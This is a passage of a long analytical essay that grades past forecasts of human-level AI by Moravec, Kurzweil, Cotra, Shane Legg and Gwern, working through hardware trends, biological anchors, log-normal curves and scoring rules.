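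Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the personal-computer forecast "remarkably accurate". Gwern produced the questions quickly for a journalist who had secured an interview, and he lists two AI models as co-authors, so the phrase may not be his own.

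It is much harder to say when Moravec expected human-level AI. *Mind Children* puts "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, though readers disagree about whether he meant a thinking machine or only a computer powerful enough to be one. In 1998 he gave at least four dates:

- home computers with the power of a brain before 2030
- "AI around 2020", in a reply to a critic
- humanlike robots in about forty years, or under thirty if "vigorous young developers" took over
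- machines that match people at everything within half a century

In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer noted that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away, and asked whether they would be like fusion power. Moravec replied that his date for sufficient hardware had moved earlier, from 2030 to about 2025. He had deliberately set a leisurely pace for the robots themselves, allowing ten years for each step from lizard to mouse to monkey to human.

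### Kurzweil's date

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. Kurzweil still expected a personal computer to reach his figure around 2020, because he started from chips designed for neural networks and assumed that their speed would double every year.

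Kurzweil allowed about another decade for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* traces his 2029 date to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he relied mostly on hardware trends and on a belief that the understanding needed for the software was also growing exponentially. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that brain science and AI were advancing more slowly than Kurzweil supposed.

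Allen had a point about the brain science. Developers built today's systems by training networks whose workings nobody fully understands, so they did not need the growth in understanding that Kurzweil counted on. If AGI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the hardware but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

Forecasters who used the method differed on how long software would take to follow hardware. In 1978 Moravec allowed no delay. In 1988 David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2015 the AI researcher Richard Sutton thought there was an even chance that software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware, so he put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040. Legg also drew on hardware trends for his date of 2028.

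### Does hardware bring the software with it?

In 1998 Moravec used the history of AI to answer the objection that a fast computer doesn't program itself. He wrote that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those available to AI programs barely improved. Critics were therefore wrong to treat three decades of slow progress as evidence that more computing power wouldn't help. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country.

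Moravec also noticed that the methods changed as computers got faster. Around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-designed feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything that way. Moravec expected learning "of all sorts" to become more important as computing grew. That prediction has held up better than any of his dates. It comes close to forecasting the mechanism behind deep learning, in which general methods that had looked hopeless became practical once computing was cheap enough.

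The economist Robin Hanson suspected that Moravec had picked convenient examples. Many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought limited computing power was the obstacle there. They worked instead on problems they thought depended on knowledge, which a faster computer would not obviously supply. Moravec replied that intelligence would take "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as trillions of operations a second. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vast amounts of computing power, but maintained that under the conditions of the time computing was "the pacing factor for AI".

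Both were partly right. Knowledge was a separate requirement, as Hanson said. But people had put an enormous amount of it on the internet for other reasons, and a network could absorb it by learning to predict text, so computing was again the main constraint.

The physicist Włodzisław Duch raised a different problem, pointing out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had measured its machines by how many logical inferences they made per second, and not much came of it. He thought that researchers could simulate a few neurons realistically or many neurons crudely, but that the crude ones couldn't do the same job. However, large numbers of crude units were enough to produce GPT-3, though each is far simpler than a neuron.

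Deep learning is therefore a good reply to the objection, but only for the years since about 2012. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, a supercomputer with the power of a human brain existed in 2004. That was eight years before AlexNet and sixteen before GPT-3, and nobody could have made it think. Comparing computers with brains gave forecasters no way to predict that delay. Hardware trends became much more informative once researchers had a method that kept improving with more computing.

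### Training, robots and early dates

Gwern's complaints were that Moravec played down training, overestimated robotics and expected things too early.

The criticism about training needs qualifying. In 1998 Moravec described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, that would process "large training sets" and copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. AI companies now do roughly this, training a model once at great expense and then running many copies of it. But he also expected learning methods more specialized than neural networks to work much better for robots, which looks like a mistake.

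The charge is fairer of his dates, which depend on the computing power needed to run a mind and leave out the computation needed to train one. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. If one of these roughly equals one of Moravec's instructions, a computer with his estimate of the brain's power, 10¹⁴ instructions a second, would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. His factory computer, 1,000 times as fast, would need 12 days. So he had thought of a machine fast enough for training but didn't ask when anyone could afford it.

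He doubted that anyone would try. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that on one "ersatz-human" when millions of real ones were available. He preferred to wait, because the price of computing fell exponentially, while spending more brought "merely linear" increases. He supposed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for AI in year 20. Firing all but ten and giving each of those ten a $10 million machine would bring the date forward only to year 14, and ten people probably couldn't make all the necessary discoveries. He didn't foresee that companies' spending would grow exponentially too.

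Gwern is right about robots. In 1988 Moravec expected a general-purpose robot for the home within ten years, but nobody could buy one in 1998. That year he expected mass-market utility robots in about five years, and a generous grader might count the robot vacuum cleaners of the early 2000s. He also expected robots with a lizard's ability to see and move by 2010. In 2004 he said that self-steering vehicles then in development had "about the brainpower of a guppy".

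Yet he also expected physical skills to be among the last that machines would master. He pictured human abilities as a landscape being slowly flooded, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. As this picture implies, machines have gone a long way in mathematics while household robots remain clumsy. Conversation is the exception, because language models became fluent long before robots became dexterous. Moravec wrongly thought that human-level intelligence would come through robots that retraced animal evolution one stage at a time. Gwern's *30 Questions* asks him where GPT-3 would fit among the lizards, mice and monkeys, and GPT-3 has no obvious place among them.

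The 1978 forecast was decades too early. "AI around 2020" was also too early by most definitions, although it was very good by that of Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models. *Mind Children* (1988) gave a forecast of forty years, which end in 2028, and the 1998 forecast put humanlike robots around 2038, so nobody can yet call either too early. If AGI arrives around 2030, the 1988 forecast will look excellent.

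### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to forecast transformative AI from the computing needed to train it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require systems about as capable as people. Deep learning let her treat software as something that computing produces. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, she first estimated how much computing a brain does, then how much it would take to *train* a neural network that does as much, and then adjusted for better algorithms.

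Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors:

- the computing that one human brain does between birth and adulthood
- the computing that the nervous systems of all animals did in the course of evolution
- a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes
- a network comparable to the brain, trained on tasks where success becomes clear after seconds, after hours to weeks, or after years

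The anchors give very different amounts of computing. The evolutionary anchor is so large that the brains of all animals other than nematode worms add almost nothing to it. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them. The combined requirement was roughly a trillion times the computing used for GPT-3, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

She then asked when somebody could afford it. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would jump to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the economy. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

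In 2023 Tom Davidson, another forecaster, added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Cotra had by then moved her own estimate earlier, to 2040.

### One bad parameter

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about almost everything that people attacked at the time. AI had improved fairly smoothly, mainly through more computing power, and companies had built data centres on roughly the scale she expected. But her date looked about twenty years too late.

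He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with data from Epoch, an organization that tracks trends in AI. The forecasters had expected "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the gain was about 200%, a tripling.

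A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. It starts in 2020, requires growth of twelve orders of magnitude and keeps every growth rate constant. The number of years is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The original forecast implies that computing power itself would grow by a factor of about 2.8 (3.6 ÷ 1.3) each year.

| Assumptions | Computing power, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Date reached |
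|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | × 2.8 | × 1.3 | × 3.6 | 2042 |
| Correct only computing power | × 3.6 | × 1.3 | × 4.7 | 2038 |
| Correct only algorithms | × 2.8 | × 3.0 | × 8.3 | 2033 |
| Correct both | × 3.6 | × 3.0 | × 10.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after its initial jump. The comparison between the rows still supports Alexander's diagnosis, because correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the ten years. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, it gave 2030.

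Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet's 2012 performance at recognizing images. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built.

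Her caution contributed to the error, but the task used to measure progress contributed more. Halving every 16 months is a gain of 68% a year, and using that figure unchanged moves the date in the simplified model only from 2042 to 2038. Alexander explains that later research found much faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, while AI companies were working on the hardest tasks their systems could almost do.

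A few people spotted the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned that Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. He mainly criticized her reliance on steadily cheaper chips, which turned out not to matter much. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra forecast. He also thought the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used fixed values for quantities that she could only guess at. This may be why she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

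One reader of Alexander's article suspected that Cotra had a date in mind before she chose her inputs. If she had started with a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander replied that she had very little choice of figure, since hardly anyone else had measured algorithmic progress in machine learning. The reader pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she evidently had other ways to reach an earlier date. Neither of them could settle the question, because it depends on what she would have done with different data.

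A more basic objection is that Alexander corrected the growth rates but not the estimate of how much computing AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that this estimate is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate. Alexander concedes that the anchors based on seconds, hours and years may all be wrong by at least a factor of ten. He thinks this hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out and the total increase in computing needed is so large.

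He is right about an error of that size, since at the actual rate of growth, effective compute increases tenfold in only about a year. But no one knows whether the error is that small. AGI by most definitions has not arrived, so Alexander judged Cotra's date, and Crox's corrected one, against what forecasters now expect. If AGI arrived in 2028, effective compute would have grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2020 rather than twelve, and Cotra's requirement would have been several thousand times too high.

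## Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI around 2028

Legg's was one of the few early forecasts of AGI that came with probabilities. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he was working at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every December. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December (Legg, 2009), he gave 2025 as the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" and 2028 as the average of the years he thought possible, weighted by their probability. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years.

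### The argument of 2009

Legg started with hardware, as Moravec and Kurzweil had. He had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, measured by LINPACK, a standard test of how fast a machine solves a large set of equations. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that the exponential growth couldn't last another decade, and both times it did. He predicted that the trend would roughly continue, taking the fastest computers to about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and that they would reach 10²⁰ before 2030 even if growth slowed a little. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. More computing power would help with that too, because it gives researchers a better tool for finding algorithms and lets them use less efficient ones.

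He also noticed graphics cards. A PC with two of the best ones could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and he had read that weaker versions sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold. When a reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts and that computer hardware must be on the wrong path, Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. A core running at a tenth of the frequency uses a hundredth of the energy, so a designer can run 100 of them on the same power and do ten times the work, provided the task splits into many small parts. Graphics cards were moving in that direction, and three years later Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of them.

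Legg divided the brain's algorithms into an easier part and a harder part. The easier part was reinforcement learning, or learning from reward by trial and error. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain does this through temporal difference learning, a method already known in computing. In this method, the learner adjusts each prediction of reward to match the next one, which is better informed. When Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's version within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of it.

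The harder part was the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, language and planning. Legg couldn't tell how much progress neuroscientists were making on it, and he suspected that their work would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He expected machine learning to supply a substitute, and guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several related methods would yield models powerful enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". Deep belief networks, which Hinton had made popular a few years earlier, are neural networks that learn one layer at a time, with each layer learning to reproduce the patterns in the layer below.

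Legg had put the same pieces together in a talk in London on Halloween, which Wood (2009) summarized in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The talk covered MC-AIXI, a program that had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a version of Pac-Man without any built-in knowledge of how to play them well. On his last slide, Legg imagined the early 2020s. Desktop computers would do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and researchers would have powerful deep learning algorithms and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGI designs, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the result safe.

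### Turning the numbers into a curve

On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the mode.

The mode and the mean are enough to determine the whole curve. If the wait starts at the beginning of 2012, its mode is 13 years and its mean is 16. When the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, the mode of the wait is e^(μ − σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

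- Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ² = ⅔ × ln(16/13) = 0.138 and σ = 0.372.
- The median is the mean divided by e^(σ²/2), which is 16 ÷ 1.072 = 14.9 years. It falls near the end of 2026.
- The middle 80% of the curve lies within a factor of e^(1.28σ) = 1.61 of the median on either side. That is 9.3 to 24.1 years, or roughly 2021 to 2036.

So in 2011 Legg thought it about as likely as not that human-level AI would exist by the end of 2026.

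The 90% range Legg published in 2009 roughly fits this kind of curve. The same calculation from the start of 2010 gives a range from mid-2019 to early 2040 if it leaves 5% of the probability at each end. But the shortest range containing 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, and he probably reported something like that.

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave dates that conflict with his earlier claim of a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Asked by which years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence if no catastrophe halted progress, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Those answers leave 10% for the years before 2018 and 10% for those after 2050, so at most 80% can fall between 2018 and 2036. They also make 2028 the median, but he had given it as the mean, and the median of a log-normal distribution always comes before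 the mean. A log-normal that starts in about September 2009 matches all three interview dates, but its mode is 2022 and its mean is 2032.

Legg's interview answer means that two different probability curves could be his forecast, and one gives much more probability to late dates. People give rough answers in interviews, so this doesn't show that he was confused.

### Scoring a forecast when half of it has gone by

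By the definitions Legg uses, AGI hasn't arrived, and about half of his probability lies in years that have already passed. A grader who can't wait for the outcome can still use the log score, taking the logarithm of the total probability that the forecaster gave to AGI arriving after today. If AGI arrives, the grader replaces that figure with the logarithm of the probability given to the year it arrived.

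Legg's forecast can be compared with two hypothetical forecasts from the start of 2012. One gives every year through 2100 the same chance. The other is a log-normal with its median in 2050 and twice Legg's σ, which puts 10% of its probability before the middle of 2026 and 10% after about 2110.

| Forecast | Share used up by the end of 2026 | Log score if AGI has not arrived by then | Log score if it arrives in 2028 | Log score if it arrives in 2040 |
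|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, from mode and mean | 50% | −0.70 | −2.77 | −4.79 |
| Legg, from the interview dates | 46% | −0.62 | −3.37 | −4.22 |
| Flat to 2100 | 17% | −0.18 | −4.49 | −4.49 |
| Median of 2050 | 11% | −0.11 | −4.06 | −4.05 |

Legg is a little behind the flat forecast for now, as anyone who expected AGI early must be until it arrives. The flat forecast gave a probability of 0.83 to what has happened so far and Legg gave 0.49, so the evidence favours the flat forecast by only 1.7 to 1. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will have given that year 5.6 times the probability that the flat forecast did. His main curve scores better than the flat forecast if AGI arrives by the end of 2038, and better than the forecast with a median of 2050 if it arrives by the end of 2035.

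The grader has to choose a deadline to compute a Brier score, and the choice greatly affects the result. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Legg's main curve scores 0.26 for that deadline, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the flat forecast scores 0.03. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's curve scores 0.13 for a deadline at the end of that year, and the flat forecast scores 0.65.

Legg's score depends just as much on how the grader defines AGI. A grader who agreed with Brockman and Huang that AGI came in 2026 would give Legg a log score of −2.61, which is better than he would get if AGI came in any later year.

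### Predictions that have come due

Several of the smaller predictions in Legg's post and talk can now be graded. One, which Gwern logged on the forecast-recording website PredictionBook, was that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. That required about nine doublings from the late-2009 record of about 1.8 × 10¹⁵, and there were about eight. Japan's Fugaku reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸ in 2020, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, became the first machine on the public ranking to pass 10¹⁸ in May 2022. Legg had written only that the pattern would "roughly hold", so he was more or less right about the trend, though his date for reaching 10¹⁸ was about two years too early.

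His prediction of 10²⁰ operations a second before 2030 looks much too high on the same test, since the leading machine was still below 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. But AI companies have passed 10²⁰ using less precise arithmetic than LINPACK requires, which neural networks tolerate. A cluster of 100,000 of the Nvidia chips that were standard in 2024 can in principle do about 10²⁰ of these less precise operations a second. The result of his desktop prediction also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Together, two of the best consumer graphics cards of 2022 managed about a sixth of 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic Legg had used for his 2009 figure, but exceeded 10¹⁵ in the less precise kind.

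At the end of 2011 Legg added that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He said it would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, all essentially learned rather than programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including some new to it.

No such system existed when the eight years ran out at the end of 2019. Readers who checked at the time found that researchers had trained systems to perform versions of each ability but hadn't tried to combine them. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It learned these skills from recorded examples of 604 tasks.

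Gato came more than two years late and doesn't quite meet the description, because it could not process sound and generally needed further training on demonstrations before it could do a new task. One reader guessed that somebody who tried hard enough could have built a proto-AGI in 2019. That may be true, but Legg predicted that one would actually exist. The prediction earns a 1 on Arb's scale, for a near miss, and fails under Luu's stricter rule. It also deserves a high rating for difficulty, because Legg predicted at the end of 2011, nine months before AlexNet, that one learned system would see, speak and move within the decade.

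He did well on safety. As he had said in his Halloween talk, no group in the early 2020s had a practical theory of how to guarantee that an advanced AI would be safe. In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and suggested that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might be close to an arms race. He said only that this might happen, so a strict grader would not count it. He also doubted that a human-level system would make itself vastly more intelligent at first. He thought it more likely that its builders would scale it up and that it would improve itself later.

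The same interviewer asked Legg what milestone would mean AGI was within five years. He chose a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw visual input and controls, and apply what it learned in one game to another. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection, but engineers trained a separate copy for each game, so it didn't transfer learning between them. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to what Legg described. If they meet his milestone, his answer implies AGI by about 2031.

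### The narrow range and the neuroscience

Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, left the first comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He objected to the 90% probability Legg had given to an 18-year range, not to the dates 2025 or 2028. Shulman argued that other people as clever as Legg, with as much knowledge of AI and neuroscience, would not have clustered their predictions in that range, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him.

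Legg answered that he knew of very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, thought about how to use it in AGI design and also took the growth of computing seriously. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, because the papers he had seen struck him as shaky and closer to philosophy. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he knew, Legg said not a lot.

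Legg had a reasonable point about cognitive science, which contributed little to the systems that later worked. But Shulman had asked why he was so sure, and Legg instead explained why he trusted his own field more than Tenenbaum's. An expert can pick the right approach and still be far too certain about when it will succeed. In the interview two years later, Legg gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050, which is closer to what Shulman was asking for.

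Gwern's much later complaint was about the neuroscience. By his account, DeepMind expected to combine modules modelled on the brain and benefit from growing computing power, eventually producing something like Agent57. DeepMind has since dropped most of that research, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, owes very little to the brain. One of Legg's readers already suspected in 2009 that neuroscience would contribute little, having read its papers for a year without finding anything that seemed distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg also expected neuroscientists to settle within about a year which form of temporal difference learning the brain uses, but they were still arguing about the basic theory more than a decade later.

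Still, Gwern's "half" is too much, at least for the date. Legg had been predicting 2025 for ten years when he wrote the post, and he described 2009 as the year he met far more neuroscience than ever before, so the neuroscience can hardly have produced the date. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reports that in 2023 he traced it instead to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He thought this would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both, and that they probably would.

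That summary describes what happened very well, but he gave it afterwards. In 2009 he wrote at length about computing and did not mention the growth of data, although data from the internet turned out to be indispensable. The two accounts also differ by about two years on when he began. The 2009 post is therefore better evidence of what he foresaw than his later recollection.

Legg also expected machine learning to do the most important job. He thought neuroscientists would not explain the cortex in time, and that general learning methods would take its place within ten years. GPT-3 appeared after ten and a half. It contains none of the methods he listed, and engineers abandoned deep belief networks soon after 2012. But he wanted a powerful, layered model that learns to generate sequences, and a large language model fits that description well. Since 2024 developers have added reinforcement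 learning, so reasoning models have both parts of his sketch.

Neuroscience may have helped him choose those parts. He recalled that many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he took its presence in the brain as a hint that they were wrong. He believed that each such hint shrank the space of possible designs "exponentially". Without the neuroscience, he could still point to growing computers and general learning methods, and still arrive at a date in the 2020s. But he would have no good reason to be 90% sure that the search would end by 2036, which was the part of his forecast that Shulman had questioned.

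Nor was he quite alone. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that his own estimate, dated October 2008, agreed with Legg's to the year.

### Restatements from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. His blog had given 2028 as the *mean* of his forecast, with the median about a year earlier, near the end of 2026. The 50% figure for 2028 came from the interview, although news reports said he had first announced it on his blog in 2011. *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that he thought there was already enough computing power and that he would not be surprised if the decade ended without AGI.

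Legg repeated his 50% estimate to the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on 11 December 2025. He was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November he raised it to 65%. Inc. Russia links the change to that month's AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, some of which nobody has checked independently. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls him one of the field's "most famously steady forecasters".

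Legg's forecast has been less steady than it looks. Each year without AGI leaves less time for it to arrive by 2028, so a forecaster who learns nothing else should lower the probability that it will. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 implied by the curve in his 2011 post, after excluding the dates that had already passed.

| Date | Legg's stated chance by 2028 | Chance left on his 2011 curve |
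|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 50% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 37% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 30% |
| November 2026 | 65% | 28% |

In 2023 his forecast matched what his old curve implied. Since then he has become considerably more optimistic about the near future than that curve implies, first by repeating the same estimate and then by raising it. That is a sensible response to three years of fast progress. But it means that if AGI arrives in 2028, his 2011 and 2026 forecasts will deserve separate credit, since the later one was much easier to make.

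The comparison also assumes that he has always been forecasting the same thing, but his wording has changed. In 2009 he wrote "roughly human level AGI" without defining it. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, since any machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. By 2023 his standard was a system that could do "lots and lots of different things" without a gap, and he said that no single test, such as winning at *Minecraft*, could show that a system had met it.

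The 50% he gave Fry was for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years later, which would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

If Legg meant full AGI in 2009, he has since made the target easier. Minimal AGI arriving in 2028 would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. That would be late, but not embarrassingly so, because those years fall between about the 74th and 88th percentiles of his 2011 curve.

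However, "roughly human level" seems to mean closer to an ordinary person than to Einstein, and the test he now proposes is stricter than anything he asked for in 2009. A system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. When executives at OpenAI and Nvidia claimed in 2026 that AGI had arrived, he could have agreed and counted his mode of 2025 as a success. He called the claims premature, although in 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

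So the new label probably hasn't made the target much easier, but the order in which he expects AI to gain abilities looks doubtful. He placed new scientific theories at the far end of the scale, years after ordinary competence. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while no system has passed his test for the tasks that most people manage every day. The results that accompanied his move to 65% are evidence of exceptional ability in a few subjects, but minimal AGI requires a system to have no gaps in its abilities.

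The new forecast will be easier to grade than the old one because it has a probability, a deadline and a test. Its Brier score will be 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives by the deadline and 0.42 if it doesn't. But the test takes months, so a system that appeared late in 2028 could not pass it until 2029.

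## Gwern Branwen, Dario Amodei and the scaling hypothesis

Legg thought that faster computers would help researchers find the right algorithms. According to the scaling hypothesis, researchers already had good enough algorithms, and making neural networks larger, with more data and computing power, would be enough to produce new general abilities. Gwern defended this idea in a 2020 essay that people often cite as a successful forecast. He did not invent it, and Amodei and Sutskever, both then at OpenAI, had been acting on it for years.

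### How guessing the next word could lead to general abilities

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text. Its error, called the loss, is larger the less probability it gave to what actually came next. Gwern described training as a series of stages, with rough figures for the loss per character in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss:

- 8 bits: the model treats every possible character as equally likely
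- about 5 bits: it has learned how common each letter is
- 3 to 4 bits: it knows words and punctuation, but the text is still gibberish
- about 2 bits: its sentences start to make sense
- 1 to 2 bits: its writing sounds human for a few sentences
- about 0.7 bits: it predicts as well as a person does

Late in training, the remaining mistakes are rare. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" after the name Janelle has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always gets it right. Forgetting that a character has died adds even less to the loss. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to keep track of people, objects and causes. Gwern therefore expected the last small reductions in loss to bring the most valuable abilities.

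Size matters because a network can often reduce its loss by memorizing. A small network trained on a little arithmetic will store the answers, since a table of a few thousand sums is simpler than a general method for adding. With enough examples, the table becomes so large that doing the sum is the simplest way to predict the next answer. Gwern thought GPT-3 had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in the same way, because its training text contained too many slightly different tasks to memorize.

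This argument explains why a model would need general abilities to reach a very low loss, but not why training would ever get it there. Gwern knew this, and had earlier thought the argument felt too much like "a magic trick". Perhaps learning the subtler lessons would take more text than exists, or the networks would stop improving long before they learned to reason.

GPT-3 persuaded him because it was a test that the scaling hypothesis could have failed. OpenAI had made its model more than a hundred times larger, and the loss was still falling as predicted. He also thought there was plenty of room to scale further. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, far less than a particle accelerator, and its design was two years old. It could take in only a short stretch of text at a time, and it had learned only from text, not from pictures, sound or video. Networks for images, games and robot hands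 had also become more reliable as they grew, although their designs differed.

### What the scaling laws could predict

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave the hypothesis a quantitative form. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, OpenAI fitted the curve

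loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day). Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model with a thousand times as much would have a loss of 1.24.

In 2017, before OpenAI published such curves, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported them for translation, speech and images as well as language. Gwern later said their paper should have been the most important of the year.

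Gwern made a mistake with these figures that weakened his case. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3, which is in bits, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. The formula uses natural-logarithm units, in which GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. So the loss had fallen by only about a quarter, yet this was enough to produce the new abilities that had astonished him. The next thousandfold increase in computing would reduce it by another 28%, a larger drop than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

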